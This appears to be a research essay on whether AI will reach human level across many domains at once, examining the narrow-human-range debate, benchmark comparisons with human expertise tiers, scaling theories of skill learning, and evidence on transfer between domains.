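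Grace called the correlations problematic but suggestive. The first step is probably the weakest, because a correlation among people with ordinary brains doesn't show that size causes the difference. Nobody has a brain seven standard deviations above the average, so the extrapolation can't be checked either. The estimate does show that slow progress by chess programs needn't predict slow progress by a better kind of learner. A commenter on a later essay, Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, explained why chess programs might have scaled so badly. The programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and each extra move of depth multiplies the number of sequences. Strong human players consider far fewer because they recognise which ones are worth pursuing.

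### Alexander's explanations for the wide range

Scott Alexander wrote that essay in 2017. He had found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing and had used the rapid rise of Go programs to support it. But he also found Grace's evidence of slow crossings convincing, so he looked for an explanation that fit both.

One candidate explanation was Grace's argument about mutations. Alexander accepted that mutations could make people differ but thought the main puzzle remained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. His objection is fair if the argument is supposed to explain where every animal belongs on the scale. But Grace used it only to show that human variation is little evidence of how hard AI is to improve, and the objection doesn't undermine that use.

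Another possibility is that evolution built human brains for things other than chess. Alexander imagined a child whose parents have blocked everything on her powerful gaming computer except Minecraft, a block-building game. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks, and it manages only a few operations a second even though the computer itself is far faster. A weak chess player may be using the brain similarly inefficiently, while a strong player has found a way to use more of its power. In that case, the worst human chess is close to the worst chess possible, so a program enters the human range as soon as it can play at all.

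The crossing times fit the unsuitable-hardware explanation quite well. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, and programs stayed within the human range for the next 49 years. In recognising pictures, which brains evolved to do, programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only 3 more to match a practised one. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which uses natural abilities such as seeing objects and steering around them. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. This shows that unsuitable hardware can't be the whole explanation, but it may still be the right one for chess and mental arithmetic.

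Alexander also suggested that a task can combine several abilities. A self-driving car might react faster than any person and never get lost, but cope badly with ice or with an animal on the road. Its average performance would fall within the human range even though few of its abilities did. He accepted that this happens but was surprised that such different abilities would so often average out to human level. One good explanation, from a commenter, is that people only compare humans with computers at tasks where both have a chance, so nobody holds contests between them at tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

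This explanation holds up best, and it matters most for whether AI reaches human level in all domains at once. A long crossing of the human range in one domain may consist of many short crossings, spread out because some parts of the task are harder for AI than others. Each part could have a narrow human range even if the domain as a whole had a wide one. AI would then reach human level at different times even within a single domain, such as driving or medicine.

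Alexander's last suggestion was that the diagram is wrong and that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. On an invented "zoological IQ", mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gained points steadily and took five years to reach chimpanzee level, it would need about 45 more to reach Einstein's, and would spend most of that time within the human range. Alexander thought this explained the data very well, but he found it shocking.

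He tried to check it with the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (5 times against 3), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). The biology doesn't settle which comparison is right, so this explanation remains possible but untested. It is also less reassuring than some may find it, because if evolution produced such a huge increase so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

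### Human scores on Epoch's scale

Pretrained models allow a test on systems that weren't built for a single task. In March 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The researchers collected human scores from published work, sorted the people into tiers by expertise and treated each tier as another model in the calculation. They then drew a straight line through the capabilities of the three best AI models at each date and found where it met each tier.

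| Tier | Who belongs to it | Capability | When AI matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists at PhD level | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | Elite contestants and best recorded scores | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

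The models went from the level of the average human to that of the domain expert in 29 months, whereas board games took decades. But the top performer is as far above the domain expert as the domain expert is above the average human, so the models are forecast to take almost five years to cross the whole range. If effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, it increased very roughly 400-fold in the first 29 months and would increase 160,000-fold over the whole range. The whole range is then wider than Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between tasks, but the part up to the domain expert is much narrower than that gap. Whether the human range is narrow therefore depends a good deal on whether it ends at the domain expert or the top performer.

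Most human tiers have only two to four scores. The estimate of the top performer's capability depends on the scores of the best player at GeoBench, a test of locating photographs, and of a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on a set of hard mathematics problems. One computer science student supplied the skilled generalist's score on the same problems. The forecast's 95% interval, from May 2027 to March 2028, does not include uncertainty about the top performer's capability. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in AI testing for *Position* (2025) and found shortcomings in how researchers had collected them, so better published numbers may not exist yet.

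The researchers also removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks before calculating. These included ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. Most people find such tests easy, but AI models have historically done poorly on them. With those 8 benchmarks included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

This odd result arose because the groups took different tests. The scale measures difficulty by how AI models do, so anyone who does well on a test that AI models do badly on gets a high capability score. Researchers had mostly given the everyday tests to ordinary people and the hard science tests to specialists, so the specialists had no chance to earn the credit for common sense that ordinary people got. When the lab filled some of the gaps with guesses, such as perfect scores for experts on tests where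 ordinary people scored above 90%, most of the expert tiers moved back above the average human.

Missing data therefore explain much of the problem, but removing the benchmarks also limits what the result can prove. The researchers deliberately kept tests on which difficulty for humans roughly matches difficulty for AI. Their scale can be used to estimate how wide the human range is on technical questions, but it can't support the premise that thresholds are aligned across domains, because they excluded the clearest cases in which they weren't.

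### Have newer models overtaken the forecast?

The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Based on models that appear on both scales, the top performer would score about 177 to 184, though this comparison is approximate because Epoch's index includes benchmarks that the lab removed. The highest score in Epoch's data up to early August 2026 was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5 in June. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would reach the top performer between mid-2027 and the end of 2027. That is consistent with the October forecast, so models up to August were not ahead of it.

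According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Models without extended reasoning, the step-by-step work that newer models do before answering, had been improving by only 6 points a year. Going from GPT-5 to the top performer would take about two years at the faster pace and about five at the slower one. That distance also depends on modelling assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as going from 115 to 130.

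The lab's own later work changed the picture more than any new model did. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), written at the end of August, gives each model and each human tier four abilities instead of one. Every benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here the θs are the four abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 for a four-option exam. This version was much better than a version with one ability at predicting scores left out of the fitting, and it could include the tests that people find easy.

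The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most. The best models had an 85% to 95% probability of already being above each human tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were probably above average humans and about level with skilled generalists in fluid intelligence, which the abstract puzzles define. The researchers expected the models to match domain experts in this ability by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. In agentic capabilities, or carrying out long tasks, the models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists, and the researchers forecast that they would match committees of experts in mid-2027. The remaining ability covered older question-answering tests that nobody had run on the newest models.

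In March the lab had expected AI to match top performers on technical tests in October 2027. By September its analysis put every model since 2023 above all the human tiers on scientific knowledge. New models can't explain this change, because it also applies to models from 2023. Between the two analyses, the researchers had added benchmarks and human scores, split the scale and moved some people between tiers. For example, they counted the Olympiad medallist's 90% as a top performer's score in March and a domain expert's in September. They also caution that scores on the science tests depend more on recall across a whole field than on the ability to do research. Specialists with PhDs scored 43% on one chemistry test, compared with 81% for the best model.

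The newer estimates are very uncertain. Researchers have recorded scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even so, four of its ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, AI was about to pass every tier on agentic capabilities but still below the average human on fluid intelligence. Both placements put AI at different human levels for different abilities, but the width of the human range within each ability remains poorly known.

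High scores on these tests also don't show that a model can do an expert's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work in November. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then had the two highest scores on Epoch's index. If the human range ends at competent professional work, AI would therefore reach the end of it later than the domain-expert line suggests.

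### What did Yudkowsky concede?

In 2025, a user on X wrote that the chart with a "tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein" had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism", but that his peers had clearly bet against him on this question and he had won. He wrote that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

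Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. That is short compared with the history of the field, but about 60 times as long as the one month in the passage that Bostrom quoted. Dividing by 75 years also makes the distance look smaller than it is in training scale, because developers have recently been increasing effective compute very quickly. At twelvefold a year, it would grow about 250,000-fold in five years. The defence works against someone who expected AI to take several decades to get from the village idiot to Einstein, but it doesn't show that little further effort is needed.

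Some readers thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much. They had understood the diagram as a claim about the space of possible minds, that we can learn little from the differences between people about how much room there is above them. Slow progress by language models does not count against that claim. Others had always taken the diagram as a forecast that AI would pass quickly from the level of a weak human to that of a genius. Yudkowsky said this second group had understood his concession correctly, and that it was not about the room above humans. The 2008 essay supports the first reading better, since it contains no forecast about time, but the passage about the month supports the second.

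A further defence is that today's models haven't tested the diagram, because they may work too differently from people to count as village idiots. AI might still cross the human range quickly once someone builds a system that thinks in the relevant way. That could be true, but it doesn't help those who argue that pretraining will take AI across the range in all domains together, because they regard today's models as early forms of the general learner. Another reader pointed out that the models are well below the village idiot in many ways and already past Einstein in others, so they have no single position on the line. Some who still expect a fast crossing attribute the slow one to the training data. They suggest that models that learn by imitating human writing may quickly reach the level of ordinary writers and then have much more difficulty going beyond it.

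## Why would training on human text raise many skills together?

A language model's training text covers nearly every subject people write about. Learning to predict that text could improve many skills together by building a general ability. Skills could also improve together because people in every field have written down examples of their work, and the model learns to continue each kind of example. In either case, we should expect broad progress until AI is near human level. Only a general ability gives much reason to expect progress to stay equally broad after that.

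### One loss for every domain

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, about 0.7 if it gave the right token a 50% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all the text. If s_k is domain k's share of the text and L_k is the average loss in that domain, then:

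total loss = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + s₃L₃ + …

The learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce this one sum. A domain influences those adjustments more if it supplies more of the text and if the model can still reduce the loss on that text further. Some loss always remains, since no model could reliably predict what a novelist will name the next character.

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues trained models on a mix of 58.4% factual documents, 19.9% documents containing code and 21.7% other material. The table below combines those shares with invented loss values.

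| Type of document | Share of text | Loss now | Lowest possible loss | Share × removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 58.4% | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.292 |
| Code | 19.9% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.060 |
| Other | 21.7% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.087 |

The total loss here is 2.21. Further training can remove 0.44 of it, two thirds of that from the factual documents. Learning half of what remains in code would lower the total by 0.030, and learning a tenth of what remains in the factual documents would lower it by almost as much. A small domain barely affects the total. If one token in 100,000 comes from proofs in an obscure branch of geometry, a model that mastered them and so removed a full unit of loss from each of those tokens would lower the total by only 0.00001.

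The loss also gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. Most of the tokens in a written proof are notation and connecting words, and only a few contain the idea that makes the proof work. A model can therefore predict the proof well on average and still miss the idea. So a single loss explains why one training run improves many domains, but not why they would improve at the same rate.

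### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered a theory of the order in which skills improve. They wanted to explain why total loss falls smoothly as models grow even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. They proposed that a model learns many small, indivisible units, such as a single fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list, which they call quanta. A well-trained model learns the most frequently useful units first, and usefulness falls off as a power law. The unit in position k of this order helps to predict a share of tokens equal to:

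p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how fast usefulness falls off, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one unit, and its loss is b before the model learns that unit and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n units, only the tokens that depend on later units still have the higher loss:

total loss = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

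Learning a unit causes a sudden drop in loss on the tokens it covers. The drops come at different times, and all except the earliest are a tiny part of the total, so together they form a smooth curve. With α = 1, for example, the first unit covers 61% of tokens, all the units after the tenth cover 5.8%, and all those after the hundredth cover 0.6%. Going from ten units to a hundred therefore removes about nine tenths of the remaining excess loss.

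The theory also predicts how much more compute some skills will need than others. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a unit, a unit that helps 100 times less often takes about 100 times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text, so a developer who increases both by the same factor needs about 10,000 times as much compute. A 100-fold difference in frequency is therefore enough to produce a gap as large as Davidson's best guess.

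Whether models reach expert level in several domains at once depends on where each domain's units fall in this order. Units that help in every domain, such as grammar or keeping track of who did what, come early. Specialist units come later and mostly improve one domain each. Progress should therefore look most even at the start, long before models reach expert level. Models reach expert level in two domains at the same scale only if experts in those domains rely on units that are about equally rare in the text. Few people in any field write at an expert level, which is some reason to expect this. But programmers publish huge numbers of working programs, while doctors mostly keep their discussions of individual patients private, so the same degree of expertise can be much rarer in one field's text than in another's.

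Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles. For each puzzle, a small network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular positions held an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real language models. In the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on several units, but concede that gradual learning, without any units, might be a simpler explanation.

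Larger experiments have since given good evidence that learning is staggered. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a fairly short interval and then levelled off. The drops had almost the same shape in every domain but came at different times. On average, the loss dropped first on tokens from books, papers and general web pages, then on those from mathematics and factual material, and finally on those from explicit reasoning, question answering and code. It also dropped late on rare tokens and on tokens that a model can predict only from a long stretch of earlier text.

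Domains therefore don't all improve at the same time, even within one run on mixed data. The curves Wang and colleagues fitted show each token's main drop in loss but can miss smaller gains, and the averages for each domain may hide a lot of overlap between domains. The order in which domains improve also does not by itself determine the order in which AI passes people, because that depends on how well people do in each domain too. Developers can also change the timing. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to documents whose tokens the model was about to learn, the loss fell 11% faster.

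The order in which a model learns skills probably depends on more than their frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually predicts a slower fall in loss during training than actually occurs. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which finishing one skill lets the next one start, so rare skills are learned sooner than their frequency suggests. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews related findings that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If expert skills in many fields depended on the same few prerequisites, they could appear close together once a model learned those. This would make AI more likely to reach human level in those fields together, but only if the skills needed little else specific to their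 own fields.

### Do knowledge and code scale alike?

Roberts and colleagues asked whether different skills need the same balance of model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the size of a model has to halve the text it trains on. Roberts and colleagues trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on 19 datasets of factual questions and programming tasks. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for code.

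The difference might have arisen only because the mix had three times as much factual material as code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80% and the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%. Adding more material of either kind raised the best model size for that skill. But when the two kinds had equal shares, the best model size was still larger for factual questions. Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts are harder to compress. One rule of syntax covers many programs, whereas a model has to store each country's capital separately.

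Two developers with equal compute could therefore end up with models that have different strengths. The larger model would do relatively better on facts, and the one trained on more text would do relatively better on code. The choice of data can matter even more. At the smallest compute budget, raising the share of code in the training data lowered the loss on code by more than moving up to the next budget did. This is evidence against the idea that a given increase in effective compute raises every skill by a fixed amount.

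This objection is modest, however, because both skills improved with compute, and a difference in their best model sizes doesn't imply that AI will match people at them at different times. Roberts and colleagues tested the different mixes only at their smallest budget and used code to stand in for reasoning in general. Model size may also matter less at the largest budgets, where a poor choice of size reduces performance less.

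### Imitation without a general ability

A model that predicts both legal briefs and records of chess games has to produce something like a lawyer's argument and plausible chess moves. It could approach human level in law and chess even if the only connection between the two skills were that people supplied both kinds of text. Once the model matched the people who wrote the text, it would have less to learn from them, so its progress would slow within the human range. Before then, its progress would look like the start of passing human level in both domains together.

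In the 2025 online debate over Yudkowsky's concession, one participant used this idea to explain why AI had not quickly surpassed Einstein. Developers can easily download ordinary human writing from the internet, but it is very hard to assemble a dataset of only the best human thinking. On this account, slow progress within the human range reflects a shortage of such data and isn't evidence that ordinary and brilliant minds are far apart.

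Another participant replied that measured progress had not slowed. The length of the tasks AI could complete had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as it had while developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining. The defender of the imitation explanation answered that this was the wrong measure. A single training run takes a model from random weights to something near human level, and developers only have to supply the compute. Going further takes new research at each step, so it can be much harder even if a graph of progress over time stays straight.

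The critic was right about the graph, and Epoch AI's index also rose faster in 2024. But models with extended reasoning accounted for much of that rise, so progress continued partly because developers added methods that go beyond imitation. The record is therefore consistent with the idea that imitation alone brings diminishing returns near human level.

If models approach human level because they train on human writing, they should tend toward that level only when people produced their training data. For example, a model trained only on weather station readings would learn to predict them with an accuracy unrelated to how well people forecast the weather. This prediction doesn't follow if the models' skills come from a general ability.

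### Can a predictor beat the people it copies?

Yudkowsky has argued that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human level, because predicting text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page gives a very large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer could easily have chosen the primes first and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it can predict the factors reliably only if it can factor the number, which is much harder. Similarly, to predict a result that a scientist copied from a laboratory notebook, a model has to work out what the experiment would have shown. Michaud and colleagues point out that even predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists takes a lot of physics.

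The argument shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but not that a model will achieve it. Prime factors make up a tiny share of human text, so learning to factor large numbers would barely lower a model's weighted loss. The model may do better to treat the factors' digits as unpredictable and improve its predictions elsewhere.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the supposed ceiling with chess. They trained three models on public games from the website Lichess, where players have ratings like those in tournament chess. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated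 each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always makes its most likely choice. Suppose that in one position, 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten worse moves. A model that has learned these frequencies and picks moves at the same rates finds the best move 40% of the time. If it always picks the most common move, it finds the best one every time. This works like a vote among the players, in which their separate mistakes cancel out.

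At a temperature close to zero, the model trained only on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the model with the 1300 limit reached about 1500. The model with the 1500 limit did not exceed its limit. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in which the models avoided a serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised setting where every expert answers the same range of questions, a model that gives each answer as often as the experts do can't outperform the best expert.

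So a model trained by imitation can exceed the best person in its data, but the gain shrank as the players got stronger, from about 450 points to 200 and then to nothing at a rating of 1500, which is an ordinary amateur's level. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players make more similar choices, which leaves fewer separate mistakes to cancel out, and the players in the 1500 dataset did choose less varied moves. All three models were the same small size, though, so the network's capacity might also have limited the gain. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

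Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, identified other ways for a model to outperform its sources. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts made different mistakes. A model can also do well when the experts share misconceptions, if people write more about what they know, because it then learns law mainly from lawyers and cryptography mainly from cryptographers. It can also combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could answer alone.

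Learning each field from its own specialists gives a model more breadth than any person has, but that doesn't mean it reaches human level in every field at once. A model that equals good lawyers at law and good cryptographers at cryptography outperforms each of them overall without surpassing the best of them in either field. Learning from specialists also fails where people who know little about a subject write most of the text about it, so even a model that only imitates people could end up above the typical expert in one field and well below in another.

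### Rewards for answers a computer can check

Chess also shows what a model can gain from a reward that doesn't depend on copying people. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program trained by reinforcement learning, became far stronger than the chess engine Stockfish. AlphaZero played against itself, and the rules of chess determined who had won, so it needed no strong players to imitate.

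Developers use a similar method to improve language models at mathematics. The pretrained model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Suppose the model solves a type of problem once in 50 attempts. In 200 attempts it finds about four solutions to learn from, and after training on them it may succeed once in 20. Further rounds can raise the rate again. The model doesn't need human solutions to copy, so the skill of human mathematicians doesn't limit how good it can become.

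Developers can run code against tests, but no program can check whether a legal brief would persuade a judge. People or another model can grade the brief, but the model being trained then learns to satisfy the graders, and their judgement limits how much it can improve. A business plan can be tested in practice, but the result may take years. Reinforcement learning can therefore take AI past the best people in mathematics and programming while AI remains within the human range, or below it, in fields where answers are hard to check.

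*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the benefits of post-training differ between skills. It compared pretrained models with the level that the better post-trained models reached after similar amounts of pretraining. The pretrained models were already close to that level on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but well below it on hard competition mathematics and on following instructions. Checkable answers can't fully explain the difference, because a computer can also easily mark a multiple-choice knowledge test. Repeated attempts can turn up a missing step in a calculation, but they rarely supply a missing fact. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other post-training.

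More pretraining could still help by giving reinforcement learning a better start, since the algorithm has nothing to reward unless the model sometimes solves the problem. Little research has measured how strong this effect is. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that earlier scaling studies usually treated the two stages separately, so they didn't show how extra pretraining changes the gains from reinforcement learning. Even a large effect would help only in domains where developers had a usable reward.

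A commenter in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, thought that the difficulty of building automatic checks was probably the main limit on models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, since the checks mostly worked for "toy technical problems". The commenter added that this difficulty restricts how developers can generate training data, not how well other models can learn from it, so a way to produce equally good data for other kinds of thinking could remove the limit. But the commenter saw no clear signs at the time that progress on technical problems was spreading to more general abilities. Unless it spreads, further reinforcement learning on mathematics and code will make AI's abilities more uneven.

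## Does learning in one domain carry over to others?

Answers outside mathematics and programming are hard to check, but this would matter less if training in one domain also improved the others, which researchers call transfer. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has made the best argument for expecting a lot of transfer. He argues that a machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit numbers too, because a single method for multiplication is easier to build than a separate one for each length. Similarly, he says, it is easier to teach a person or an AI to get around physical places in general than to teach them to get around every kind of place except parking garages.

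Bensinger thinks the sciences overlap in the same way. Physicists, chemists and biologists all form hypotheses, work out what they imply, choose informative experiments and notice results that don't fit. An AI that could do all of this in physics would already have much of what it needs for chemistry. His evidence is that people can do all the sciences, even though evolution never selected for skill at astrophysics and the brain has no special machinery for any one science. He concludes that whatever makes this possible must be fairly general.

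The argument is convincing for the mental operations that scientists share, but it applies less to knowledge that belongs to one field. A chemist knows how thousands of substances behave, and a physicist could not in practice work most of this out from quantum mechanics.

### Able to learn chemistry, or already good at it

Bensinger's claim is about what an AI could learn. He says it is easier to build an excellent AI physicist that could become at least a passable chemist than one that could never learn chemistry, however many textbooks it read. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also defines "STEM-level AGI" in terms of potential, as an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people do. A system could meet this definition and still lack ability in physics, as many smart people do.

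A model with the potential to master every domain may still reach human level in them at very different times. To reach human level in all of them at about the same time, the model must be good at chemistry by about the time it is good at physics, or must need so little extra training to learn chemistry that the delay hardly matters. Suppose a model takes 1,000 units of training to learn general reasoning, then learns ten sciences one after another. If each science takes 5 more units, the model finishes the first at 1,005 and the last at 1,050, which is nearly the same time. If each takes 500, the same general reasoner finishes the first at 1,500 and the last at 6,000.

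People are closer to the second case. A professor of physics could have become a chemist, but would need years of study to become one now. Isaac Newton worked on alchemy for decades and left little that later chemists could use. He had the general ability, but he lacked good data and the concepts that chemists developed in the following century.

A pretrained model has an advantage over Newton, because its training text includes chemistry textbooks as well as physics textbooks. It should therefore learn much of the chemistry it is capable of learning during the same training run. How much it learns depends on how well the text covers the subject and how many examples the model needs.

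In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger grants that someone could in principle build a narrow system that matched smart humans across all the work in one hard science. But he very strongly expects people to build general reasoners that can do this before they build such a narrow system. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that AI can get far ahead of people in part of a science without any general ability to do science. It doesn't refute Bensinger's prediction, because it does one task in biology and not all of a biologist's work.

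### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result seems to rule out general learners. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved several "no-free-lunch" theorems. The relevant one is that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other on cases it has not seen.

A tiny example shows why. A problem consists of four yes-or-no questions, and the learner sees the answers to the first three. There are sixteen possible answer keys. Whatever the first three answers are, exactly two keys fit them, one with "yes" as the fourth answer and one with "no". If every key is equally likely, any prediction is right half the time. A method that looks for patterns does no better than a coin toss, or than a method that always bets against the pattern. The same reasoning works for any number of unseen yes-or-no questions:

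average accuracy on unseen questions, over all possible answer keys = 1/2, for every learner

We can't show by logic alone that learning in one domain carries over to another. If every combination of a possible physics and a possible chemistry were equally likely, knowing all of physics wouldn't help with chemistry.

The standard reply is that real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. Most possible answer keys have no pattern, but in the real world objects persist, similar causes usually have similar effects, and molecules obey the same laws in every laboratory. Suppose that in nine tenths of the problems people meet, the fourth answer continues the pattern of the first three. A learner that extends patterns is then right 90% of the time, compared with 10% for one that bets against them. The first learner would do badly in worlds where patterns usually break, but the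 real world is not like that.

This reply is enough to defend the possibility of a general learner, and the human brain is an example of one. But it doesn't establish how much structure any two real subjects share. Contract law and geometry both need careful deduction, so practice at deduction should help with both. Contract law also depends on several centuries of court decisions, which no one can learn by studying geometry. Only experiments can show how much of what makes one subject difficult is shared with another.

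### How much data does pretraining save?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They pretrained models on English text and then trained them further on a limited amount of code in the programming language Python. For each result, they calculated how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. The extra Python it would have needed is the "effective data transferred". When Python was scarce, this formula fitted the results well:

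data transferred = k × (Python data)^0.18 × (number of parameters)^0.38

Here k is a constant that depends on the two kinds of data. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a transfer worth several hundred times as much Python as the model saw, so reading English greatly helped it learn to predict code.

A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much transferred data, which gives some support to the idea that AI will reach human level in all domains at once. But with ten times as much Python, the transferred data grows only 1.5-fold, so it becomes nearly seven times smaller relative to the Python itself. Pretraining on other material therefore helps most when a model has little data in the new domain, and adds little once it has plenty. Hernandez and colleagues found that it could even hold small models back. They also measured loss,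 and a model can get much better at predicting code without becoming a much better programmer.

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on code helps with other tasks. They pretrained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on world knowledge by up to 4.2%, relative to training on text alone. Programming scores rose far more, by as much as twelvefold. But code takes the place of other text in the training data, and models trained mostly on code scored much lower on world knowledge.

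If other skills follow the same pattern, transfer will narrow the gaps between a model's abilities but not close them. A developer who doubles the amount of code in the training data should expect a large gain in programming and a small one in law.

### Training on mathematics alone

By 2025 researchers could study transfer in models that already reasoned fairly well. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved in other domains. Gains consistently carried over more in models tuned with reinforcement learning than in models tuned on worked examples, and the tuning method predicted transfer better than model size or design did.

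Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They further trained copies of one pretrained model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems only. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives percentage scores on some of the tests.

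| Test | Before | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA, medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
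| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

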